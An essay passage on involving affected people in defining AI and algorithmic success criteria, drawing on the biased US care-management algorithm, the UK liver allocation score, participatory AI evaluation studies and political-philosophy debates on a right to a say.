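Sometimes the omission doesn't matter much. If short waits contributed only a tenth as much to welfare, moving all the effort to filled slots would raise welfare from 5.4 to 10. In the model, attributes compete for resources, but in practice some improve together. A city that cleans its water supply only to prevent cholera will also prevent typhoid.

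Another remedy is to keep changing the score. When the clinic puts 20 units into filled slots and 80 into short waits, an extra unit adds about twice as much welfare in filled slots as in short waits, so the managers have picked the right thing to score. At 50 and 50 the two are equally valuable, and a manager who checked at that point would stop trying to fill more slots. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, regular updates like this guarantee improvement until the attributes that matter most are equally valuable. If the robot might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in the score, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

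Updating also requires someone to notice what is happening to the omitted attributes. That's easy in the model, where the person who sets the score also lives with the results. It's harder at the clinic, where the managers set the score but don't sit in the waiting room with the patients.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Health systems in the United States use software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra help to people with complex health problems. The software's designers assumed the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and many designers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Past bills make future costs fairly easy to predict. But a patient who struggles to get to a doctor may have small bills despite being seriously ill.

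Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, so patients with the same predicted cost were not equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share to about 47%. A developer who tested only how well the software predicted costs could have missed this disparity.

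The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to fix the software by having it predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Patients devised neither the old target nor the new one.

This counts against premise 3, that a score defined without a group's involvement doesn't securely count that group's interests. Outsiders wrote both scores, and the second counted Black patients' illnesses far better than the first. An advocate can reply that those patients' interests still weren't securely counted, because the fault lasted until a research team with unusually good access to records happened to look for it, and the manufacturer then chose to cooperate. That reply is fair, but it supports compulsory audits at least as much as it supports putting patients on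 the design team.

### The UK liver score

The United Kingdom has too few donor livers for everyone who needs one, so any rule for sharing them out makes somebody wait. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the health service considered three goals: giving each liver to the patient most likely to die without it, the patient likely to live longest with it, or the patient whose life it would extend the most.

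NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, set up a working unit in November 2013 to compare systems for allocating livers. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it asked the unit to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. These success criteria left out how patients felt while they waited. A year later the unit recommended ranking patients by how much longer they would live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

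The resulting Transplant Benefit Score came into use in March 2018, as part of the National Liver Offering Scheme. It uses 21 criteria for the patient and seven for the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. When a liver from a brain-dead donor is offered to an adult, the score usually governs the offer. Livers from people who died after their hearts stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

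The score counts survival only over the next five years. A 30-year-old might live for two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old might live for one year without and ten with. The transplant would then give the younger patient 28 extra years and the older patient nine. But within the five years that count, the younger patient gains three years and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

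Researchers modelled the real score using records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, together with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, even though standard measures of how ill they were did not differ by age. The model predicted that both groups would survive about 1,600 days of the five years after a transplant, but that without one the older patients would live 263 days and the younger ones 861. The five-year limit removes the advantage that younger patients would get from their longer futures, but it doesn't favour older patients by itself. The decision then depends on predictions of who will die soonest, which may be inaccurate, partly because of biases in the waiting-list data.

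The score did well by its designers' standard. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates evened out across the ages. Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives a range of 6% to 12% for the years since, which include the pandemic.

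Patients had a part in the original design. NHS Blood and Transplant discussed the principles behind its liver policies at annual meetings with patient groups. In March 2015, three years before the launch, the working unit's proposal drew a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Writing for the charity in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, Walmsley (2015) said that transplant benefit was the best model in principle, but that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The statistical modelling already predicted that fewer young people would receive a liver in their first year on the list. Walmsley asked for at least three scheduled reviews in the first five years, with patients involved. Allen and colleagues also list an "M. Walmsley", probably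 the same person, among the members of the groups behind the scheme.

The designers therefore didn't exclude patients, but patients had more opportunity to comment than power to decide. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote on the Liver Advisory Group to each transplant centre and one to a representative for child patients, but none to patient groups. If the same rules applied in 2015, the charity could warn the people choosing the score but couldn't outvote them. The five-year limit stayed. It had a practical basis, since the designers lacked longer-term data.

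When the scheme came up for review in April 2025, seven patient organisations all accepted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they wanted the review to reconsider how the score treated age and to give more weight to years of life beyond the fifth. They also asked for independent experts to check the calculation, for a clear public explanation of it, and for quality of life to count in decisions about who is offered a liver. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa, but a score made up only of predicted survival gives no weight to those years.

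The review agreed with much of this. In *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review from September 2025, PSC Support welcomes the draft's recommendations for a simpler score based on need that includes quality of life and does not use unadjusted age. The draft also recommended an appeals process. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and implementation would follow. Manas also reported that NHS Blood and Transplant had recruited patient partners for its advisory groups, which now need them present for a quorum.

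Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy was to update the score faster than the harm builds up. NHS Blood and Transplant recalculated the score's estimates in 2022 and stopped whether a patient was in hospital from affecting the score in 2023. But PSC Support complains that other changes, agreed by the scheme's own advisers, were not made for more than five years. The problem with the five-year limit took even longer to remedy, although a patient charity had pointed it out before the scheme began. Looking beyond five years would also send some livers back from older patients to younger ones, and the older patients would have reason to object. Kidney allocation in the United States has involved a similar conflict.

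## What harmed groups know that others miss

The designers of the UK liver score could predict from their own model that younger patients would lose out, but not what years on the waiting list would feel like. The error reading holds that leaving a group out makes a score more likely to fail it. This is true only if patients know relevant things like this that outsiders can't learn from records.

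### The wearer and the shoemaker

In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the public should not share in deciding policy, because the issues were too remote from ordinary people's lives for them to have an informed opinion. The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that whoever wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who never hear what people need will end up governing for the benefit of a few.

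A double-booked patient at the clinic knows that she waited fifty minutes. She doesn't know that a tool flagged her as likely to miss her appointment, and she may blame a slow doctor. She also doesn't know whether ending double-booking would shorten her wait or add weeks to someone else's. Dewey's example of the wearer who knows that a shoe pinches supports only the claim that people know when they are harmed, not that they know the cause or the remedy.

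Some harmed people can work out what went wrong, while others don't notice the harm. A Universal Credit claimant who compared two payslips with a reduced payment could have worked out that the system had counted two months' wages as one month's. Families who drink water from lead pipes don't feel the lead harming them.

### Standpoint theory and epistemic injustice

Standpoint theorists hold that what people know depends on their social position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. They also hold that marginalised people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and that research on power should begin with these people's lives. A cleaner, for example, has to learn her manager's habits to keep her job, but the manager doesn't need to learn hers.

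Belonging to an oppressed group doesn't automatically give anyone better knowledge. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, describe two common criticisms of the theory: that it assumes the members of an oppressed group share a fixed identity, and that it reverses the social hierarchy, so that those with the least power know the most. *Why Standpoint Matters* reports general agreement that a workable version of the theory must avoid both mistakes.

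Milanovich, in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the view that a standpoint has to be achieved. People have to examine their own beliefs critically to reach one, since the ideas they grew up with may hide or excuse the way others treat them. One double-booked patient knows what it is like to wait. If twenty of them compare notes, notice that the same people always wait longest and ask the managers why, they are close to having a standpoint. A company that invites one member of a harmed group to a committee for an afternoon will probably learn only what that person has experienced.

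In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways such knowledge can fail to reach the people in charge. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener give someone less credibility than they deserve. One of Fricker's examples is the white jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it and people like them have had little part in shaping its concepts. Before activists began to speak of "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, a woman driven out of her job by her boss's advances had no accepted name for what he had done, and others could dismiss it as flirting.

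Either injustice can spoil a clinic's efforts to collect feedback. If a receptionist assumes that a patient with a foreign accent is exaggerating, the patient's complaint goes no further. If patients don't know that the clinic uses a tool's predictions to double-book appointments, they will write "long wait" on the feedback form and managers will look for a slow doctor. A more sympathetic receptionist would solve the first problem, but the clinic would have to tell patients how the tool works to solve the second. Fricker's claims don't imply that harmed people are always right. A listener does them no testimonial injustice by doubting them because the evidence is weak, provided the listener would doubt anyone else on the same evidence.

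### Affected people write different criteria

Several recent experiments asked people to write or check success criteria for AI systems. Such an experiment can produce three findings, each of which could occur without the next. Patients at a clinic, for example, might write different criteria from the managers'. The patients' criteria might also measure more accurately how well the clinic serves them, and the clinic might then serve them better.

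In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI to assess a model that rated borrowers as good or bad credit risks. The researchers had trained the model on German loan records containing 20 facts about each borrower. In sessions of about an hour and a half, each participant explained what fairness meant to them, learned about eight standard fairness metrics, and built their own criteria with special software and a researcher's help.

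Participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard metric unchanged, but only two of these compared people by age or gender, the legally protected features that experts usually check. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as anyone else with good credit. The other 32 combined standard metrics, used new ones or, in 18 cases, set rules for how the model could use information. One person ruled out any use of gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone.

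So these criteria differ from common practice, but the comparison is only with experts' published work, because Luo and colleagues didn't give bankers or fairness researchers the same task. They also didn't recruit a harmed group. Twelve of the 18 participants had already had a loan approved. One recalled being rejected for being an immigrant, but most tried to imagine how the model might treat other people.

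Some of them may also have been right about a harm but picked a remedy that doesn't prevent it. Ten criteria required the model to leave certain facts out altogether, but other facts can stand in for a missing one. For example, foreign-worker status may reflect race, so a model that isn't given an applicant's race could still treat applicants differently by race.

In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) asked four pupils from one American eighth-grade class to check how a language model, GPT-5.1, had labelled their conversations. The model had labelled each sentence that pupils said while working on maths together. Adults had written the labels, and teachers and other educators had labelled more than 41,000 utterances by hand as a standard for testing the model.

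The pupils agreed with most of the labels. But the model had marked Ximena as off-task when she said that maths "pisses me off", and she objected that she had been talking about maths. Diego had said he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", which the model labelled as a claim and as disagreement with his partner. Diego said he had only been guessing, and asked why there was no label for a guess.

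Four pupils are too few to show how often the labels are wrong, but one is enough to show that the list has no label for guessing. Diego knows best whether he was guessing, so his correction on that point makes the measure more accurate, not just different. Ximena's objection is harder to assess. She knows what she was discussing, but if teachers use the label to find conversations that have stopped helping anyone learn, whether it was right depends on how her complaint affected the lesson. She also has an obvious reason for not wanting the label.

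### Whether their criteria are more valid

Outsiders sometimes write criteria that are plainly mistaken. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Participants reviewed pictures of objects from their own culture, or descriptions of those pictures, and said what a good picture must show. The researchers turned the points participants agreed on into checklists and had the language model GPT-4o write others for comparison.

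One of the objects was a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch. GPT-4o's checklist called for a display that gives visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, GPT-4o left out the black disc on the drumhead that the drum needs for its tone. For the kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, GPT-4o's checklist largely matched the one from the workshops.

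GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model could well get the notetaker right, as could anyone who sells them. But the blind participants also had a preference that an outsider could not have looked up. Notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. A picture of either is accurate, so the choice belonged to the participants. They wanted pictures to show braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and suit their campaigns for public investment in accessible technology.

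Johnson and colleagues then tested the checklists on the workshop pictures, and the verdicts matched the majority's opinion for more than 80% of the pictures. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of how well the checklists would do on new pictures, because they had written the checklists from those same opinions. Participants disagreed on a third of the pictures, so the researchers left out the most disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it.

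The same circularity affects *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). Three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, each had a lead who worked out with members how they wanted others to see them. The leads rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict each lead's ratings. They then tested each model on 90 to 120 new images, but still used the same lead's ratings as the right answers.

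On a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the trained models scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, and the best standard image metric scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. None of the three differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In any case, a model trained on someone's ratings would be expected to predict their later ratings better than a metric that used none.

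The experiment shows that standard metrics mostly miss what the leads care about. It can't show that the leads are right, but that hardly matters for some questions. If a group is deciding how it wants to appear in pictures, its considered wishes are the answer, and the only doubt is whether one lead speaks for the members. But pictures of blind Kenyans in schools and jobs are also meant to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless. Whether the pictures change anyone's mind is a question of fact, and the group could be wrong about it.

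Such judgements matter more when platforms use them to moderate abuse. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, 175 of which they classed as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four AI models rate how ableist the comments were, from 1 to 10.

| Who rated the comments | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments |
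|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Disabled and non-disabled people gave the harmless comments almost the same ratings, so disabled people weren't simply quicker to take offence. Some of the models rated harmless comments as more ableist than people did. For example, one commenter pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6, so a platform that relied on Claude's ratings might have deleted an objection to ableism.

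Disabled people's judgements therefore differ from other people's. It is harder to say whether they are more accurate, because Phutane and colleagues found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, so disabled people's own judgements helped determine which comments counted as ableist. Researchers could avoid this circularity by using the survey's toxicity ratings. The survey defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion, so researchers could record who leaves and see whose ratings predict it best.

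Disabled people don't always prefer the judgements of other disabled people. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist language in short stories, explain the problem and suggest better wording. The researchers merged the answers into one set of notes for each story and had GPT-4o write another. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that an AI had written them all. These participants agreed with each set roughly 72% of the time, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23% preferred the human ones.

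The comparison is imperfect because Smith and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the merged human notes before editing them. The participants also liked GPT-4o's notes partly for their clear and consistent style, which has little to do with knowledge of ableism. Still, the result counts against the idea that only members of a group can say what harms it. GPT-4o presumably learned much of what it could say about ableism from disabled people's writing, so their knowledge was still necessary even though they didn't have to take part directly.

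The people who marked the stories often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, agreement among people with the same kind of disability ranged from 0.18 to 0.40. This fits the standpoint theorists' warning against treating a group as if its members all thought alike. A designer who consults one disabled person learns an opinion that others with the same disability may not share.

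### Adaptive preferences

Some of Smith and colleagues' participants saw nothing ableist in a story until they read the notes on it. The notes may have persuaded them too easily. The participants may also have been so used to ableist language that they no longer noticed it, which would be a problem for anyone who treats a group's own judgement as the standard.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have lowered their hopes to fit what they can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which many widowers but hardly any widows described their health as poor. Sen took this as a sign that the women had learned to expect little. Similarly, clinic patients who have always waited two hours may tell a survey that ninety minutes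 is fine. If the managers then give waiting time a low weight, they will underrate the patients' interest in shorter waits, even though they consulted them.

Outsiders can misuse this idea. When disabled people say they are happy with their lives, a designer may conclude that they have lowered their expectations only because the designer can't imagine a good life with a disability. Dismissing what they say for that reason would be what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. A fairer test is to tell people how others are treated, offer them a real alternative and see whether they change their minds. The clinic could run a morning session without double-booking and count how many patients ask for it.

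People who have adapted to bad treatment complain too little. The objection therefore gives designers a reason to distrust satisfied survey answers, but hardly any reason to distrust complaints.

### Where experts know more

Some harms take so long to appear that nobody notices them at first. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in. Other harms show up only when people are compared. A patient at the specialty clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied could have timed her own wait, but only someone with everyone's records could have found the racial gap in waiting times. Similarly, a rejected job applicant can't see whom the screening software accepted.

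Experts are usually better at establishing causes. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop participant who knew a woman whose mother had died of a heart attack a couple of months after a Covid vaccination. The participant complained that people dismiss anyone who raises such a case as an "anti-vaxxer". A single death can't show whether the vaccine caused it. To find out, researchers have to compare heart attacks among large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The participant may still be right that calling someone an "anti-vaxxer" is a poor answer to their worry.

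The workshops were about "erasure", which a team of researchers had earlier defined roughly as speech that disempowers social groups by treating different people as if they were the same. Their definition came with a list of 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering. Nguyen and colleagues asked 23 people in New York for their own definitions and examples before showing them the experts' version.

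The participants largely agreed with the experts but found gaps. The experts had defined erasure as something a single statement does. One participant thought it was also erasure if a chatbot asked for a hundred love stories always wrote about a man and a woman, even though no single story would count as erasure. Others wanted the list to include failures to credit a culture for its creations, as when a company repackages the Chinese game of mahjong and sells it as an original product.

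However, the participants gave no examples of six of the 12 patterns, including calls to shut a group out and refusals to accommodate its needs. They accepted these once they saw them on the list, though they argued that a women-only event doesn't erase anyone. A list they had drawn up alone would have missed half of the experts' patterns. Their agreement with the rest is weaker evidence than the gaps they found, because people who saw the finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

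About half of these participants used AI in their work, and Nguyen and colleagues deliberately did not recruit from any one harmed group. The researchers suggest changes to the definition but didn't build a measure from it. The workshops therefore give some evidence that the original definition was incomplete, but none yet that the changes would make measurements of erasure more accurate.

### Whether anyone ends up better off

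None of these experiments measured whether anyone's life improved. No bank used the participants' fairness criteria to grant a loan, and no school tested whether a label for guessing helped pupils learn maths.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* tested its trained models as filters. They let through between 20% and 50% of the images the leads had rated as bad, compared with 95% to 100% for an untrained model. They also removed between 10% and 31% of the images the leads had rated as good. If a company installed these filters, its users would probably see fewer bad pictures of disabled people. Nobody has tested whether that would help a blind student in Kenya get a school place or a job.

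The randomised trial of monitors for premature infants showed that such tests are possible. A health system with forty clinics could let patients rewrite the scheduling score at twenty of them and have managers rewrite it at the other twenty, giving both groups the same records and the same amount of time. It could then compare waiting times and patients' health a year later. If the clinics where patients rewrote the score did no better, the error reading would be much less convincing for decisions like these.

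## Whether affected people have a right to a say even when it does not improve the result

Suppose the trial in forty clinics shows that the scores patients wrote work no better than the managers' scores. The error reading would let the managers go back to writing the scores alone, but the entitlement reading would not, because it does not base the patients' claim to a say on the results. Many people think of elections this way, and would object to rule by generals even if the generals ran the economy slightly better than elected politicians. Philosophers developed most of the arguments for this view with states in mind, so they need checking before anyone applies them to a clinic or a software company.

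### The all-affected principle

According to the all-affected principle, people whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. He applied it only to governments, but several contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend it to companies and charities, whose decisions can affect people just as deeply.

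One argument for the principle, similar to Mill's, is that people in charge tend to neglect the interests of those who can't influence them. If managers at the forty clinics looked after patients equally well without giving them a say, the argument would not apply there.

The argument from autonomy would still hold if giving affected people a say did not improve the result. People have an interest in directing their own lives, and other people's decisions set many of the conditions for doing so. No patient can control a hospital's waiting list alone, so the closest she can come to directing her own life in this respect is to share control of the list with everyone else on it. But, as with paternalism, such a small share is worth little to someone who mainly wants to direct her own life.

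Being affected can't be enough to give someone a vote. A new café may ruin the older one across the street, but the older café's owner has no right to vote on whether it opens. Dahl saw similar problems and asked whether people affected by schools but not by zoning should vote only on schools, and whether those who pay more tax should have more influence. He also mentioned a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections.

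Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, there is reason to investigate. The investigation may find that the real problem is something else, such as the denial of a basic right. The principle is hard to object to in this form, but showing that a clinic has violated its patients' rights requires a further argument.

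### Reasons that everyone could accept

Under the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Immanuel Kant had proposed a similar test for laws, but a ruler could apply Kant's test alone, by working out what people could consent to. Habermas thinks people need to actually hold the discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that legitimacy requires people to take part in justifying decisions, though they also expect the results to be reasonable.

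A real discussion matters because planners are poor judges of which of their reasons other people could accept. The managers of the double-booking clinic might sincerely believe that patients who often miss appointments could accept longer waits, and might not think of a patient who missed three because the bus company cut her route.

Rainer Forst, a former student of Habermas, argues that everyone has a basic right to justification, meaning that nobody may impose a rule on them without reasons they could not reasonably reject. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others, and general, so that they answer everyone's objections, not just the majority's. The clinic's managers could not tell double-booked patients that their time counts for less unless the managers would accept the same treatment in the patients' place. Forst also thinks people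 need institutions where they can demand and contest reasons, so it isn't enough for a company to publish an explanation.

Both views face a problem when people disagree deeply. Steingrüber and Baum warn that the people affected by an AI system might all agree on too little to regulate it. For example, patients on the UK liver list can probably agree that nobody should buy a place, but not on how many years of survival the score should count. They also point out that a democratic process needs its own rules, such as equal votes, which some people might reasonably reject. A right to justification can still help the patients who lose out, because somebody has to answer their objections, but it doesn't settle whose objection should win.

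### Equal standing

Relational egalitarians care about how people stand towards one another as well as what each person gets. On this view, people who are bound by someone's decisions and can't influence that person in return are in an inferior position, even if the decisions are excellent. The philosophers Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny argue that only democracy avoids this. David Estlund objects to arguments for democracy that rest on fairness alone, since tossing a coin is also fair. An egalitarian can answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, takes everyone's judgement into account and gives it equal weight.

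*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) applies this idea to AI. It draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argues that domination exists when some people can set the conditions of others' actions without any reciprocal control. It also cites research on courts and similar settings, which finds that people are more satisfied with a process that seems fair, whether or not they win.

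Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues that comes close to testing whether a say matters when it changes nothing. Groups of people used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the algorithm's rules to them did not make them think it was fairer. They did think it was fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule the algorithm, even though 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as support for giving people a voice, but they admit that participants may just have found that no better division was available. The participants' belief that the process was fair also can't establish that they had a right to a say.

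Equality arguments best fit lasting, one-sided relationships, such as the one between a welfare office and the people who depend on it. They fit brief encounters less well, since a driver who obeys a stranger directing traffic after a crash doesn't become the stranger's inferior.

### Legitimacy without a say

On Raz's service conception of authority, people who do better by following an authority's directives should follow them instead of weighing the reasons again, even if they had no say in them. Suppose a hospital tells junior doctors to start treatment whenever a patient's infection score passes a certain level. If a doctor saves more patients by following the rule than by using her own judgement, she ought to follow it, whether or not she helped to write it.

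Raz's account is harder to apply to the patients, because the hospital's rule directs the doctor, while the patient just receives the treatment or doesn't. Steingrüber and Baum draw a similar distinction for AI generally. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed doesn't command its passenger to go slower, because it leaves the passenger no choice. They conclude that the more pressing problem with AI is usually coercion, whereas Raz's account is about when people should obey.

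Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government psychologists could choose better friends for a man than he would choose for himself, but it is still better that he chooses. The exception would protect a patient's decision about whether to have a transplant, but it doesn't obviously cover the order of the waiting list, which no patient could rightly decide alone.

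Some critics argue that serving people well is not enough to give an authority legitimacy, even over the people it directs. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis, who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he is so bad at the job that production will slow down. George serves his own purposes best by doing what the Nazis tell him, so by Raz's test they have authority over him, which seems absurd. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power. A company using Raz's account would therefore have to show more than good results.

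Under Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, the procedure that produces a decision must do better than chance and be the best available, or close to it, and people must be able to defend it "in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view". A company can't meet this standard by appealing to its own ethicists if reasonable people could doubt that those ethicists know best. But the standard doesn't require everyone who may be harmed to take part. For example, a fair jury's verdict can bind a defendant even though she doesn't sit on the jury.

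An elected legislature can also authorise power over people who had no direct part in the decision. Hardly anyone who pays a tax helped to draft it, yet most people think a parliament can rightly impose it. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that an AI system does not dominate citizens if their elected government ordered it, though it may still oppress a group whose views the government ignored. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, cites research showing that American policy often favours industry and the richest people over everyone else. Children and most foreign residents also can't vote for the legislature.

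### Himmelreich's objections and the replies

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections: the call rests on weak grounds, participation is redundant, it uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, it is morally short-sighted, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call.

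According to the objection about weak grounds, participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so advocates of participation need to show that AI requires democratic legitimation. Himmelreich accepts that power may require such legitimation if it is coercive, has a pervasive impact on people's lives, or involves them in a shared system of cooperation. But he thinks AI meets none of these conditions, as *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains. He claims that AI mostly enters systems that are already coercive, which Stone and Mittelstadt dispute. He attributes AI's pervasive effects to the social structures around it, and denies that it creates or extends any system of cooperation.

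Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts have adopted it so widely that nobody in a modern society can opt out. That may be true, but nobody can opt out of electricity either, and customers don't usually claim a right to help design power stations. The reply supports public control over how far AI spreads better than it supports a patient's right to a say in one hospital's score.

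On pervasive impact, they argue that an AI system can't be separated from the society around it, since its designers build values into it that then shape people's lives. Wielinga and Buijsman's more direct counterexample is that social media networks and search engines couldn't exist without their algorithms, so Himmelreich can't attribute their influence to an older institution.

Neither reply disputes what Himmelreich says about cooperation, but organ allocation looks like a problem for him. Donors, their families and patients cooperate in a national scheme, and the score sets the terms of their cooperation. Himmelreich could answer that the scheme existed before the score. He would then have to explain why a system of cooperation needs new legitimation only when it is created or extended, even though changing its terms can determine who lives.

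The redundancy objection is that democracies already have institutions to govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave a lot undecided. Suppose a law permits generative AI as long as it watermarks its output. Companies may then replace their translators with AI, even though the legislature didn't decide that question when it passed the law. The example shows that existing laws leave companies with a great deal of power. But the legislature could also address this with another law, so it doesn't follow that translators should take part in each company's decision.

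Himmelreich notes that the most marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so participation may favour those who are already better off. His critics concede much of this. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation takes a lot of resources, and want representatives of the affected groups, rather than everyone, to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking for their help mainly with governance, because design takes more work and is more likely to benefit the company. They also think it is unfair to ask for help from people who can't take part effectively.

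Himmelreich also thinks broad participation is morally short-sighted, because the public has its own oversights. For example, a panel of hospital patients might push for shorter waits and forget the people whose doctors never referred them. Lin cites studies suggesting that citizens can overcome some of their biases in deliberative mini-publics, where a randomly selected group learns about an issue and discusses it before making recommendations. But somebody has to choose the question, and a panel asked only about waiting times may never hear about referrals.

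Himmelreich's last objection is that democracy is the wrong response to injustice. If a hiring tool discriminates against a minority, a majority vote may leave it in place. Lin points out that Himmelreich is thinking of democracy as elections or adding up votes, and that deliberation might do better. Wielinga and Buijsman also expect a process to help if it represents oppressed groups effectively, but they grant that there may be better ways to stop discrimination. The case of the American care-management software supports Himmelreich here, since researchers and the manufacturer reduced its racial bias without asking patients to vote. But for Wielinga and Buijsman, the main reason to give people a say is how doing so treats them, so people should still have one even if another remedy works better against discrimination.

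Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They grant that democratisation may still have drawbacks. Even if they are right about all eight, rebutting these arguments does not establish a right to a say. The case for that right still has to rest on autonomy, justification or equality.

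The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich wants to make the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, and Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him that more participation isn't always better. Zimmermann goes further, arguing in an essay for Publix that people who care about democratic legitimacy should ask how to increase direct democratic control over AI. Pettit's republicanism supports Himmelreich's position here, as long as the public can control the officials and challenge their decisions.

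### A benefits tool and a hospital score

The right to a say looks strongest when a government uses an AI tool to decide who gets benefits or whom to investigate for fraud. The state can cut off a claimant's income, and she can't apply to a different state. She may deal with the welfare office for years, and the office has nearly all the power. Himmelreich's own test also supports a right to a say here, since he accepts that coercive power may need democratic legitimation.

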